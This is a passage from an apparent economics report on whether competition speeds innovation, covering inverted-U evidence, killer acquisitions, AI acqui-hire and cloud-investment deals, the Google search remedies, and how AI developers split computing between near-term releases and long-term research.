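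The copying rate matters because laggards that copy quickly catch up even when they have little reason to do research. The firms are then level most of the time, and competition makes level firms do more research. If laggards can hardly copy at all, more competition can slow innovation in the industry, however much competition there already is. In the model, therefore, moderate competition is not always best.

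The earlier version by Aghion, Harris and colleagues was more favourable to competition. It let a leader get any number of steps ahead and measured competition by how easily customers could substitute one firm's product for the other's. For most values tested, growth kept rising as competition increased. A little copying almost always raised growth because it brought firms level more often, but too much always reduced it because firms had no reason to pay for a lead that would vanish at once.

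### The British evidence

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues tested their theory on 311 companies listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by the average number of US patents per company, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. Their measure of competition, c, was 1 minus the average profit margin in the industry, after deducting an estimated cost of capital. An industry with a 10 per cent margin scores 0.90, and one with no profit scores 1. Actual scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.99.

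With allowances for lasting differences between industries and for changes common to every year, they estimated

log(expected patents) = 387.46c − 204.55c² + industry and year effects

The peak is at c = 0.947, or a margin of about 5 per cent. According to this equation, an industry with a 10 per cent margin would produce 36 per cent fewer patents than at the peak, and one with a 1 per cent margin would produce 31 per cent fewer.

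Successful innovation can change profit margins, so innovation might be affecting measured competition rather than the other way round. To address this, "Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship" used changes in competition that came from government policy, including privatisations under Margaret Thatcher, the European Union's single market programme and remedies imposed after investigations by Britain's competition authority. The estimates hardly changed. The data also supported the model's predictions that the productivity gap between firms would be wider in more competitive industries and that the inverted U would be steeper where the gap was narrow.

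In *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman raised several objections. One was that a quadratic curve that rises to a peak must then fall, even if the data only level off. In a later paper, *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”* (2025), he fitted a curve that could level off, and still found a probability of over 99 per cent that innovation first rises with competition and then falls. But this result depends on assuming that the curve has the same shape in every industry, from furniture to computers. He also remained concerned that the original study compares patents with profit margins in the same year, although research takes time.

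Profit margins are also an awkward measure of competition in studies of research, because companies normally deduct research spending from profit straight away. A company that does a lot of research can therefore look as though it faces fierce competition. Anthropic's operating loss in the first half of 2026, for example, would give it a score of 1.04 even before deducting the cost of capital, higher than any industry in the British data. That score reflects how much Anthropic was investing more than how little it could charge above the cost of running its models.

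### Tests that disagree

Studies of American companies have found no inverted U, but they disagree on whether innovation rises or falls with competition. *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (Hashmi, 2013) used exchange rates to isolate changes in competition among listed manufacturers and found that more competition was associated with slightly fewer patents. *Competition and Innovation: Evidence from US Patent and Productivity Data* (Correa and Ornaghi, 2014) found faster technological progress in more competitive manufacturing industries, measured by either patents or productivity.

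Hashmi suggested that British firms may have been closer to one another in technology than American ones. He extended the model to let leaders get more than one step ahead, and found that the effect of competition on innovation can be positive, negative or an inverted U, depending on how close the firms are. He added that differences in the data could also explain the conflicting results.

Correa (2011), in *Innovation and competition*, also challenged the original British result, concluding that the inverted U did not hold. According to Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, he found that competition and innovation rose together before 1982, when the United States set up a specialised court for patent appeals, but had no clear relationship afterwards.

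Griffith and Van Reenen list support for the inverted U from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France, and evidence against it from Sweden and Japan. A Spanish study found a positive relationship and suggested that laggards may innovate to avoid bankruptcy, which the original model leaves out. Griffith and Van Reenen judge that the inverted U has "held up reasonably well", although the average effect of competition is more often positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper. The claim about the average effect seems safer than the claim about the inverted U, because it does not depend on finding the same curve in every country.

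### Chinese imports in Europe and the United States

China's rapid export growth gave economists another way to study competition, because it affected some Western industries far more than others. *Trade Induced Technical Change* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2016) examined companies in twelve European countries and found that those facing more Chinese competition increased their patenting, productivity and use of information technology. Part of the evidence came from textiles and clothing, where Europe removed import quotas after China joined the World Trade Organization.

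American companies seem to have reacted in the opposite way. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, estimated that when China's share of an American market rose by one percentage point, companies in that industry produced about 1.35 per cent fewer patents, spent about 1 per cent less on R&D and sold 0.8 per cent less worldwide. They used the growth of Chinese imports in eight other rich countries to separate the effect of China's growing capacity from changes in American demand.

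The estimated decline in patenting depends on allowing for trends that began before the Chinese imports arrived. Patenting had long been growing in computers and stagnating in chemicals, and computers later faced much more Chinese competition. Without an adjustment for these industries, the estimated effect is close to zero. But comparing each period's change in patenting with the trend before 1991 also shows a clear decline, as do two other methods based on changes in trade policy.

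Both sides have used the inverted U to explain the difference. If European markets started out less competitive, Chinese imports could have moved them up towards the peak while pushing American markets further down the other side. In the American data, the decline was larger among companies that were already less productive, less profitable, more indebted or less capital-intensive, as one would expect if competition discourages laggards. However, only the difference by capital intensity was statistically significant.

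There may be less to explain than this debate suggests. Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On “Trade Induced Technical Change”*, found coding errors in one of the European study's tests. Once they corrected the errors, the positive effect on patents disappeared or became negative. They also objected that the study added one to every company's patent count so that it could take logarithms of counts that were zero. In the textile data, average patents per company fell by 94 per cent between 2000 and 2005 both where quotas had restricted Chinese imports and where they had not, largely because many recent applications were still pending. Adding one to each average changes the fall to 39 per cent in the first group and 63 per cent in the second, so Chinese competition appears to help.

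In *A reply to Campbell and Mau* (2021), Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen answered that the criticism concerned only one of their nine results. The others included higher productivity, more use of information technology and a shift of business towards more advanced companies. But the patent result most directly contradicts the American study, and it now looks weak. An inverted U can also fit almost any pair of opposite results after the fact. This explanation would be more convincing if researchers had measured where each market stood on the curve before the imports arrived.

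A surge of cheap imports also differs from the competition in the step-by-step model because the American companies lost sales as well as profit margin. Their patenting fell roughly in proportion to their size. In Shapiro's equation, a company that expects to sell fewer units gains less from cutting the cost of each one. AI developers have faced cheap Chinese competition while their market grew several times over, so the American result probably overstates the harm to their incentive to innovate.

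### More firms, more approaches

Rivalry can also help because nobody knows in advance which line of research will work. Bento (2014) added this idea, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, to a model of innovation in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*. If more firms try different approaches, the best result is likely to be better, even if each firm does less research. An industry could then keep progressing faster as competition increases, even while innovation by individual firms follows an inverted U.

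Suppose the value of each attempt is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The best of n independent attempts is then worth 100n/(n + 1) on average, which is 50 for one attempt, 67 for two, 75 for three and 80 for four. If each attempt costs 10, a second is worth paying for, but a third is not because it adds only about 8. The firms might still make a third attempt, since each hopes to win customers from the others.

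Igami and Uetake found a similar pattern of diminishing gains when they studied later mergers among hard-disk makers. Griffith and Van Reenen's summary of the study says that innovation increased when the industry went from one firm to two and from two to three, but that the effect of further competitors was unclear. These results come from simulations based on an economic model of the industry from 1996 to 2016, so they depend on that model and may not apply elsewhere.

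One company can also pursue several approaches. Google had two separate AI laboratories until it merged them in 2023. But its managers could decide that one approach was enough, whereas no single manager can make that decision for OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their independence matters less if they all choose the same approach, which could well happen when they hire from the same small group of researchers and compete on the same tests.

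### How close the leading AI developers are

The top position on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index changed hands within three weeks in the autumn of 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October, although only selected users could try it (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day, and it came third.

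Over a longer period, the rest of the field has moved closer to the leader. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied 422 models from 59 organisations on LM Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. On the usual chess scale, a model 100 points ahead wins about 64 per cent of comparisons. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the first and tenth models shrank by 53 per cent, and the gap between the first and fiftieth by 66 per cent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold.

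Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. In a study of new releases from twelve developers, trailing the best rival by 10 more points was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. Some of this could be chance, since an unusually low score tends to be followed by a higher one, but the study's checks suggest that chance does not explain all of it.

These findings fit a market in which copying is easy, though users' votes may exaggerate how much the field has converged. If two models answer an ordinary question well, voters cannot tell which would be better at a week-long programming task. Open models, for instance, lag closed ones by about twice as long on tests with private questions as on tests with public ones.

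Overall, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly level, with a larger group some months behind them. The step-by-step model has only two firms, so it cannot represent this directly. Its account of competition between level firms applies best to the three leaders, and its account of laggards to the others. Copying seems fast, so under the model tougher competition among the leaders would probably speed up progress, as it did in the calculation with a copying rate of 5.

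The leaders' products differ, which makes staying level with rivals more profitable. Raman and colleagues found that developers' models kept some distinct strengths even as their overall scores converged. Google's and Meta's models, for example, tended to be relatively strong in creative writing and relatively weak in coding and mathematics. These differences grew and then shrank over the period. If they keep shrinking, customers will find it easier to choose on price, which would strengthen the escape-competition effect.

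Lower prices would also leave AI companies with less money. This effect is absent from the model, whose firms can always pay for as much research as they want. The discounts that OpenAI and Anthropic offer software developers give each company more reason to get ahead but less revenue to spend on research. As long as investors cover the lost revenue, the stronger incentive can have its full effect. If investors stopped, competition could slow research at the weaker companies even though they had more reason to innovate.

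Leading AI developers also behave differently from the leader in the theoretical model, which stops innovating until its competitor catches up. They have good reason to release another AI model while they are still ahead, because customers will pay for a more capable one and the next competing release is probably only weeks away. An AI model's revenue share halves in about three months, so a long pause would be expensive.

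### Do the laggards give up?

The theory predicts that laggards will do less research when the profit from catching up is small. Meta did the opposite in 2026, when it was behind the leaders but had third-quarter capital expenditure that exceeded the cash from its operations. Much of that spending pays for running AI services rather than for research, but a company that had given up on catching up would not spend this much.

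Meta has more to gain from catching up than the profit on model sales, because better AI also makes its advertising more effective. If catching up would bring a laggard 1 from selling access to its model and 6 from its other businesses, its effort in the simplified example would be 7, rather than the 1 it would be from model sales alone. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba have similar reasons to continue. Price competition in the model market should therefore discourage them less than it discourages a company that sells only models.

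Open-weight developers without other large businesses, such as Moonshot, are a better test of the theory. As it predicts, they spend much less than the American leaders. But they also have less money and fewer advanced chips, so their lower spending does not show that they have less incentive to innovate. They can learn from published methods and from the outputs of stronger models, which the theory treats as copying. They may also do well without catching up, because a cheap model that is six months behind is good enough for many customers, whereas a laggard in the theory earns nothing.

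The LM Arena data show no sign that laggards are giving up. The catch-up effect was positive at every level of overall performance and strongest among the weaker models. However, this part of the study covers only developers that released enough models to analyse, so it would exclude a company that gave up after two disappointing models. No developer publishes figures showing how its research budget changes when it falls behind, so the prediction remains largely untested for AI.

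Laggards can also catch up faster than one step at a time. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and an early version of its Grok 3 model reached the top of LM Arena in February 2025. The company did not have to repeat every advance of the previous decade, because much of the knowledge was public and it could hire people who had the rest. It still needed a very large data centre. A company with enough money seems able to catch up on methods.

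### Quick releases and small steps

Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra in September and replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra about two months later. In the step-by-step model, every step is the same size, so more steps mean faster progress. But a real developer can release the same year's improvements as one large step or six small ones.

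A small lead is valuable enough to make early release attractive. At the pace Zhang and colleagues measured, the frontier advances by about 0.14 standard deviations in seven weeks. Their estimate of how buyers respond implies that a lead of that size would raise the market share of a version with few users by nearly half. A developer that held back a finished improvement until it had more to offer would lose those sales, and a competitor might release something similar in the meantime.

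The number of releases, like the number of patents, is a poor measure of innovation. Progress over a year is a better one, and by that measure competition has certainly produced more than cosmetic changes. But a developer that expects to lose the lead within weeks has much more reason to put its best researchers on the next release than on a method that might take five years to work.

Some releases also bring improvements that capability rankings don't measure. Gemini 4 Neon did not take the lead, but as a coding agent it performed about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 at roughly half the cost per task. For a customer that runs thousands of such tasks a day, the savings could matter more than which model ranks first.

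## Buying, hiring from and supplying rivals instead of out-innovating them

In the step-by-step model, a firm can escape competition only by improving its product. A real firm can also buy the competitor, hire away its key staff, or control something the competitor needs. Any of these may protect profits more cheaply than research.

### Drug projects that ended after a competitor bought them

In the 2000s the drug company Questcor had a US monopoly on a type of hormone drug used for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the US rights to a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, but did not develop it. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) tried to find out how common such purchases are.

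"Killer Acquisitions" tracked more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies, before and after any change of owner. It counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of disease by the same mechanism. Before the purchase, overlapping projects had progressed at a similar rate to other acquired projects. Afterwards, they were 23.4 per cent less likely than the others to show development activity in a given year. The difference was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs and among buyers whose own patents had a long time left, where a buyer has the most to lose.

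Cunningham and colleagues also tested more innocent explanations. The result holds even for companies with a single drug, so it doesn't depend on buyers dropping the weaker of several projects. Hiring the scientists also seems unlikely to have been the main aim, because only 22 per cent of the inventors went to work for the buyer, and those who did produced fewer patents than before. Overlapping purchases also cluster just below the price at which companies must notify US regulators, and buyers were especially likely to end the projects in those deals.

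To estimate the share of "killer" purchases, the authors assumed that a fraction n of overlapping buyers wanted only to end the project, while the rest developed theirs at the normal rate. The yearly chance of development activity was 13.4 per cent for overlapping projects and 17.5 per cent for other purchased ones, so

13.4 = n × 0 + (1 − n) × 17.5

By this estimate, 23.4 per cent of overlapping purchases were killer acquisitions. Since 22.7 per cent of purchased projects overlapped, killer acquisitions made up about 5.3 per cent of all purchases. The estimate rises to 7.4 per cent if overlapping projects are compared with projects that nobody bought. The two estimates amount to 46 to 63 purchases a year. If overlapping projects had continued at the same rate as those nobody bought, about 4 per cent more drug projects would have continued across the industry.

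This strategy works unusually well for drugs, because patents cover particular molecules and a replacement takes years to test. But a company that bought an AI developer and shut it down would still face others that knew much the same methods. It would be like the monopolist described earlier, which had to buy four equally good inventions to keep newcomers out.

There is some evidence of a similar problem outside the drug industry. *Acquisitions and their effect on start-up innovation*, an OECD study of 60 countries, found that start-ups patented less after being bought, and that their buyers did not patent correspondingly more. But patents are an incomplete measure, because a buyer may use a start-up's technology without patenting anything new.

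### Start-ups that hope for a buyer

Banning these purchases could also reduce innovation, because many founders start companies in the hope of selling them. In a 2020 survey by Silicon Valley Bank, 58 per cent of American entrepreneurs thought they would probably end up selling to an established company.

Eisfeld (2025), in *Entry and Acquisitions in Software Markets*, used a model of the business software market to estimate how restricting purchases of start-ups would affect the entry of new products. In the model, banning all purchases reduced entry by about 16 per cent in the average market. Blocking only high-priced purchases by incumbents, which still lets founders sell to other buyers, slightly increased it.

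Acquisitions may also change how much research companies do and what they work on. Letina, Schmutzler and Seibel (2024), in *Killer Acquisitions and Beyond*, point out that an incumbent that can buy an innovative newcomer may do less research itself. Cunningham and colleagues add that founders who hope to sell to an incumbent may develop close copies of existing drugs, because these threaten it most. In Denicolò and Polo's model, from *Acquisitions, innovation, and the entrenchment of monopoly*, acquisitions always encourage invention in the short run but may reduce it in the long run.

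### The dispute over the "kill zone"

Venture capitalists use the term "kill zone" for markets close to a large platform's business where start-ups have trouble raising money. *Kill Zone* (Zingales, Kamepalli and Rajan, 2020) explains how a platform's acquisitions might create one. Suppose a start-up launches a better social network, but app makers would have to pay to adapt their apps to it. If they expect Facebook to buy the start-up and add its features to the existing service, they will wait, because their apps will then work at no extra cost. The start-up therefore attracts fewer apps and users, so it is worth less on its own and Facebook can buy it cheaply. Investors who foresee the low price won't fund similar companies.

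Zingales and colleagues looked for this effect in nine purchases of software companies for more than $500 million each, seven by Google and two by Facebook. In the three years after a purchase, venture investment in similar start-ups fell by over 40 per cent relative to software as a whole, and the number of venture deals fell by over 20 per cent. Investment also fell after large purchases by other software companies, but only about a third as much. Nine purchases is a very small sample, though, and the relative number of venture deals was already falling before the purchases.

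Koski, Kässi and Braesemann, in *Killers on the road of emerging start-ups*, used a much larger sample, covering more than 700 product markets and purchases by six technology giants. They compared markets where a giant had bought a company with similar markets where none had. Within five years of the first purchase, the difference between the two groups in the rate at which new companies appeared had fallen by over 20 per cent in both the United States and the European Union. Gugler, Szücs and Wohak (2023), in *Start-up Acquisitions, Venture Capital and Innovation*, also found a clear fall in venture investment after purchases by five of these giants, but mixed effects on innovation.

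The American markets in Koski's study had attracted unusually many new companies before the giants arrived. If giants tend to buy companies in fashionable fields, the later decline could be a boom ending by itself. Koski and colleagues matched markets by industry and recent growth to reduce this problem, but that may not remove it.

Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions*. They compared start-ups similar to 2,023 American ventures acquired between 2014 and 2016 with start-ups similar to ventures that stayed independent. Average venture investment in start-ups similar to the acquired ventures roughly tripled, perhaps because an acquisition shows other investors that a field is promising. Acquisitions by the big platforms did not have a significantly different effect. Two of the three researchers have consulted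 for companies the study covers, and one of them worked at Amazon in 2019 and 2020.

The finding about the big platforms may rest on few cases. Jin and colleagues report that five giants made only 1.42 per cent of technology purchases between 2010 and 2020. At that rate, their sample would include about 29 purchases by the giants. An ordinary purchase may well encourage investors while a very large one by a dominant platform discourages them, and these studies do not rule that out.

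### When protecting newcomers raises innovation

Rules that protect newcomers from a dominant firm involve a similar conflict, because a successful newcomer hopes to become dominant itself and would then be restricted by the same rules. Segal and Whinston, in *Antitrust in Innovative Industries* (2007), work out which effect is stronger. In their basic model, a challenger invents a better product each year with probability φ. A successful challenger competes with the incumbent for a year, then replaces it and remains the incumbent until another invention displaces it.

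Suppose a new rule changes a newcomer's first-year profit by E, an unchallenged incumbent's yearly profit by M, and an incumbent's profit in the year a newcomer displaces it by I. Let δ be today's value of 1 received next year. The rule raises innovation if

E + δ[(1 − φ)M + φI] / [1 − δ(1 − φ)] > 0

Suppose φ is 0.2, δ is 0.9 and the rule shifts 10 from the displaced incumbent to the newcomer. An innovator gains 10 immediately and can expect to lose 10 when it is later displaced, a loss worth 6.4 today. The rule therefore adds 3.6 to the reward for innovating. But if the rule also costs unchallenged incumbents 2 a year, the reward falls by 5.1, and on balance the rule discourages innovation.

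In the model, limits on exclusive contracts avoid this conflict because they increase a newcomer's reward without reducing what it can later earn from each customer as an incumbent. Suppose the incumbent can charge each customer 10 above cost next year unless a better product appears, which has a 20 per cent chance. A customer who is free to leave is then worth 8 on average. A customer will sign an exclusive contract only for a discount of 2, to make up for losing the chance to switch, so a customer under contract is also worth 8. The incumbent gains from the contract only because newcomers have fewer customers to win and so do less research.

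Segal and Whinston also find that fast market growth weakens the case for protecting newcomers, because an innovator then earns more of its profit later, as the incumbent. This could matter for AI, where developers accept losses today in the hope of much larger sales.

In one model, voluntary deals between an incumbent and a newcomer should encourage innovation because both sides gain. Zingales and colleagues disagree for platforms, because the expectation that a newcomer will be sold can lower the price it gets.

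### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

The largest technology companies now buy fewer start-ups. Bottan and Gautier (2025) examine purchases by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Companies at most three years old with no more than 50 employees made up 32 per cent of these purchases between 2015 and 2019, but only 8 per cent between 2020 and 2025. The total number of purchases also fell sharply.

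Instead of buying an AI start-up, some dominant technology firms have licensed its technology and hired its founders and many of its staff. The licence fee pays the start-up's investors, and what remains of the start-up stays independent or is sold to another company.

| Deal | Reported payment | Who moved | What became of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Two of three founders and most of about 70 staff | The Pi chatbot stayed online, but Inflection turned to business software |
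| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff | The chatbots continued, increasingly on other companies' open-weight models |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 staff | Another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest and kept selling the coding tool |

None of these products disappeared, unlike the drugs in killer acquisitions. But Inflection and Character.AI largely gave up building frontier models, so the deals removed two possible competitors. Both companies needed far more money than they earned and might have given up anyway.

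The buyers also put the people they hired to work. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had left Google to start Character.AI, and when they returned, Google made Shazeer one of the technical leaders of Gemini. Google may have innovated faster as a result, even though the market had one fewer independent developer.

Google made its deal to hire Windsurf's leaders just after OpenAI's agreement to buy the company for about $3 billion had lapsed, so Google also kept a competitor from getting them. Many of Windsurf's other employees initially expected to receive little or nothing. If such deals became normal, talented people would have less reason to join a start-up as ordinary employees, even if founders and investors still did well.

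Regulators have treated some of these deals as mergers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection, but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor with few users. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but dropped the matter after national authorities withdrew their requests for a review. American agencies reportedly opened inquiries into the Inflection and Character.AI deals.

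The British decision was reasonable given the evidence about Inflection's chatbot. But a regulator that looks mainly at current users will clear most purchases of young competitors, which matter for what they might build later.

### Cloud companies that fund their competitors

Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell computing capacity to AI developers, own shares in some of them and compete with them. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Together, the three partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment.

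The cloud companies received shares in the developers or rights to part of their revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to restrict what the developers did. The developers had to spend much of the money on their partner's cloud. The staff warned that this could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers, and for other companies to get computing capacity and engineers. They also noted that the cloud companies could see confidential technical and business information. A cloud company that knows what a developer is planning can imitate it sooner, which reduces the developer's reward for innovating. Two of the five commissioners objected to the report's discussion of possible harm to competition.

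The partnerships have since become less exclusive. Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud supplier. In October 2025 it gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts but kept a stake of about 27 per cent. A further agreement in April 2026 allowed OpenAI to sell its products through any cloud provider. By then, Amazon had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft had also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and had added Claude to its Copilot assistant (Besanson, 2026, *The Inference Bottleneck*).

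Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon and Google and sells Claude through all three large clouds. In April 2026 Amazon offered to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Google reportedly up to $40 billion. A developer with several suppliers can more easily leave one that treats it badly, although only a few companies could supply enough capacity.

These deals also created much of the competition the leading companies now face. Microsoft's money and computers helped OpenAI launch ChatGPT, which threatened Google's search business. Amazon and Google invested billions of dollars in Anthropic before it had much revenue. If regulators had banned such investments in 2019, there might be fewer frontier developers today.

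Owning part of a rival gives a firm less reason to harm it as a customer, but also less reason to compete with it. Court documents showed that Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic in early 2025, without voting rights. Suppose that giving Anthropic poor cloud service would cut Anthropic's profit by 100, increase the profit of Google's own AI products by 40 and reduce Google's cloud profit by 30. Google would gain 10 if it had no stake, but with the stake it would also bear 14 of Anthropic's loss and end up 4 worse off. If a better Gemini model instead shifted 100 of profit from Anthropic to Google, Google would gain only 86 overall, so it has slightly less reason to compete.

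### When a supplier gains by serving rivals badly

Besanson models a company that sells app developers access to its AI model and also sells its own app. The company can give rival apps slower or less reliable service. Economists call this foreclosure if it shuts competitors out of the market. A cloud company that supplies AI developers it competes with has a similar choice, although Besanson does not model that case.

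In the model, the supplier gives its own app better service than its rivals' apps if

αms₁(1 − s₁ + s₂) > pρη / q

The left side measures what the supplier gains by making its own app relatively better. Here α is the importance of the AI model to an app's quality, m is the supplier's profit margin on its own app, s₁ is that app's market share and s₂ is the share of each rival app. The right side measures the fees the supplier loses when rivals close or go elsewhere. Here p is the fee a rival pays for access, ρ is the chance that a rival does business with the supplier, q is the quality of service the rival gets, and η is how strongly ρ responds to q.

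Suppose the supplier earns 2 in access fees from each customer of a rival app and 10 from each customer of its own app. Slowing its service to the rival makes 100 customers leave the rival app, so the supplier loses 200 in fees. If 30 of them move to its own app, it earns 300 from them and is 100 better off overall, but if only 15 move, it earns 150 and is 50 worse off.

Foreclosure is therefore most attractive to a supplier with a profitable app, low access fees and customers who cannot easily use another AI model. Besanson's formal model has only one supplier, but Besanson accepts that competition among suppliers, and software that lets apps switch between AI models, would make foreclosure less attractive.

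The paper also estimates how much better each supplier would serve its own app. This gap equals the left side of the condition minus the right, divided by a cost parameter set to 1. Besanson gives a gap of 0.27 for Google, but the paper's baseline values produce at most about 0.08, even before subtracting the lost fees. Besanson calls the figures illustrative, and they aren't a sound basis for judging how likely any company is to favor its own app.

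A company's access to a rival's technology can depend on who owns the company. In June 2025, while OpenAI was expected to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude at short notice. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. Windsurf regained access after Cognition bought it. Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, competes with Windsurf, but Anthropic kept supplying other competitors, so the episode looks more like a refusal to supply one major rival, OpenAI, than an attempt to shut out competitors in general.

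A supplier can also keep its best model from most customers. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, to about a dozen partners. Besanson notes that limited access can benefit society if the model is dangerous, but also that excluded companies cannot build products on it. The commercial effect on those companies is the same whatever the supplier's reason for limiting access.

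### Google's search contracts and the AI remedies

A dominant firm can also make it hard for rivals to reach customers. This was the main issue in the US government's search case against Google. Google's payments for default placement resemble the exclusive contracts in Segal and Whinston's model, except that they went to phone makers and browser companies rather than to users.

In September 2025, a year after ruling against Google, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in his remedies decision that generative AI had changed the course of the case. Tens of millions of people were asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine. He thought AI companies were better placed, financially and technologically, to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft.

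Mehta banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine and for its Gemini assistant, so that Google could not use the same methods to dominate AI. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban all payments for default placement, though a later order limited default contracts to one year. Google must also share some of its search index and data about users' searches with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. An OpenAI executive had testified at the remedies trial that Google turned down OpenAI's request for access to search results for ChatGPT.

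The two kinds of remedy affect the incentive to innovate differently. Limits on exclusive contracts make it easier for newcomers to win customers, which raises innovation in Segal and Whinston's model. Data sharing also helps newcomers, but its effect on innovation is less certain because it reduces what Google, or any later company in its position, can expect to earn from building a better index.

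The Justice Department had also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money, and the department dropped the demand in March 2025.

Google appealed the monopoly ruling in January 2026. The Justice Department and most of the states that had joined the case filed their own appeal in February, so the remedies could still become weaker or stronger.

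## How AI developers divide spending between the next model, long research and safety

A developer can keep up with its rivals through research without doing any long-term work, if it spends everything on a model due in three months. Developers use computing for four main things: answering customers' requests (inference), the final training run of each released model, the experiments that prepare for those runs, and open-ended research not tied to a planned release. They publish very little about how much computing each one uses.

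### Where the computing goes

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best documented. It spent $1.8 billion on inference, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that it spent about another $5 billion on research and development. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), disclosed their spending on research computing when they sold shares in Hong Kong, so Denain and Wu could compare all three companies.

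| Developer and period | Computing for research and development | Final training runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | about $500 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |

The training costs of the Chinese models are rough estimates. Denain and Wu divide the number of operations in a run by the speed of the chips to get the hours of chip time, then multiply by a rental price. They assume that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their top speed in the main stage of training and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Under those assumptions, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations could cost from $3.6 million to $17 million. A single video model accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's training computing. Without it, MiniMax's share falls to about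 12 per cent.

The other 80 or 90 per cent includes small trial runs for the next model, the production of artificial training data, and models that the company never released. A developer that cared only about its next release would still need most of these, so this share is not a measure of long research.

Later figures are larger but no more detailed. Epoch AI reports a projection that OpenAI would spend $9 billion on research computing in 2025, and puts OpenAI's total computing budget for 2026 at about $50 billion. Neither figure separates experiments for the next model from work that might take a decade. No developer publishes that division, the expected length of its projects, or how many long projects it has stopped.

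Even much fuller disclosure might not show how developers divide spending between short and long research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies report every two weeks how much computing they use for customers, safeguards, research that makes models more capable, and other research, and how much sits idle. Outside auditors would check the reports. Because the reports are meant for monitoring a slowdown in AI development, they would not need to separate three-month projects from ten-year ones.

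Spending on computing may also be a poor guide to how much long research a company does. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 improvements to training methods that Meta and DeepSeek used in their models. The computing needed to develop the more demanding improvements doubled each year, but about half of the 36 could have been developed with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. A company could support many researchers working on ideas that need so little computing without noticeably raising its computing bill.

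### Signs of shorter horizons

Without figures on how AI developers divide their spending, outsiders have to judge from what the companies do. The clearest sign that competition led them to focus on shorter-term work is Meta's treatment of its research laboratory, FAIR. Meta set up FAIR in 2013 under Yann LeCun to do open, long-term research. After a disappointing model release in April 2025, it created a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and recruited for it at enormous expense. That October it cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR but none in the new group building its most advanced models. LeCun announced his departure a month later.

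The evidence about OpenAI is more mixed. In December 2025, soon after Google released a strong model, Sam Altman declared a "code red" and reassigned staff to improve ChatGPT. The projects he delayed were mostly other products, including advertising and shopping tools. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left the following month to pursue research that he said was hard to do at OpenAI. The Financial Times then reported that researchers working on anything other than language models struggled to get computing power. Mark Chen, the company's head of research, replied that long-term, foundational research still received most of it. That may be true, depending on what he counts as foundational.

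Competition can also shorten the work on a single model. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI decided against a larger run because it would have taken too long in a competitive market.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was making researchers wait six months to publish generative AI papers it considered strategic, and requiring more approvals for publication. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper under the new rules. However, secrecy may give a company more reason to fund long-term research, since Arora, Belenzon and Sheer found that firms do less research when rivals use the results. Others then lose the chance to build on its discoveries.

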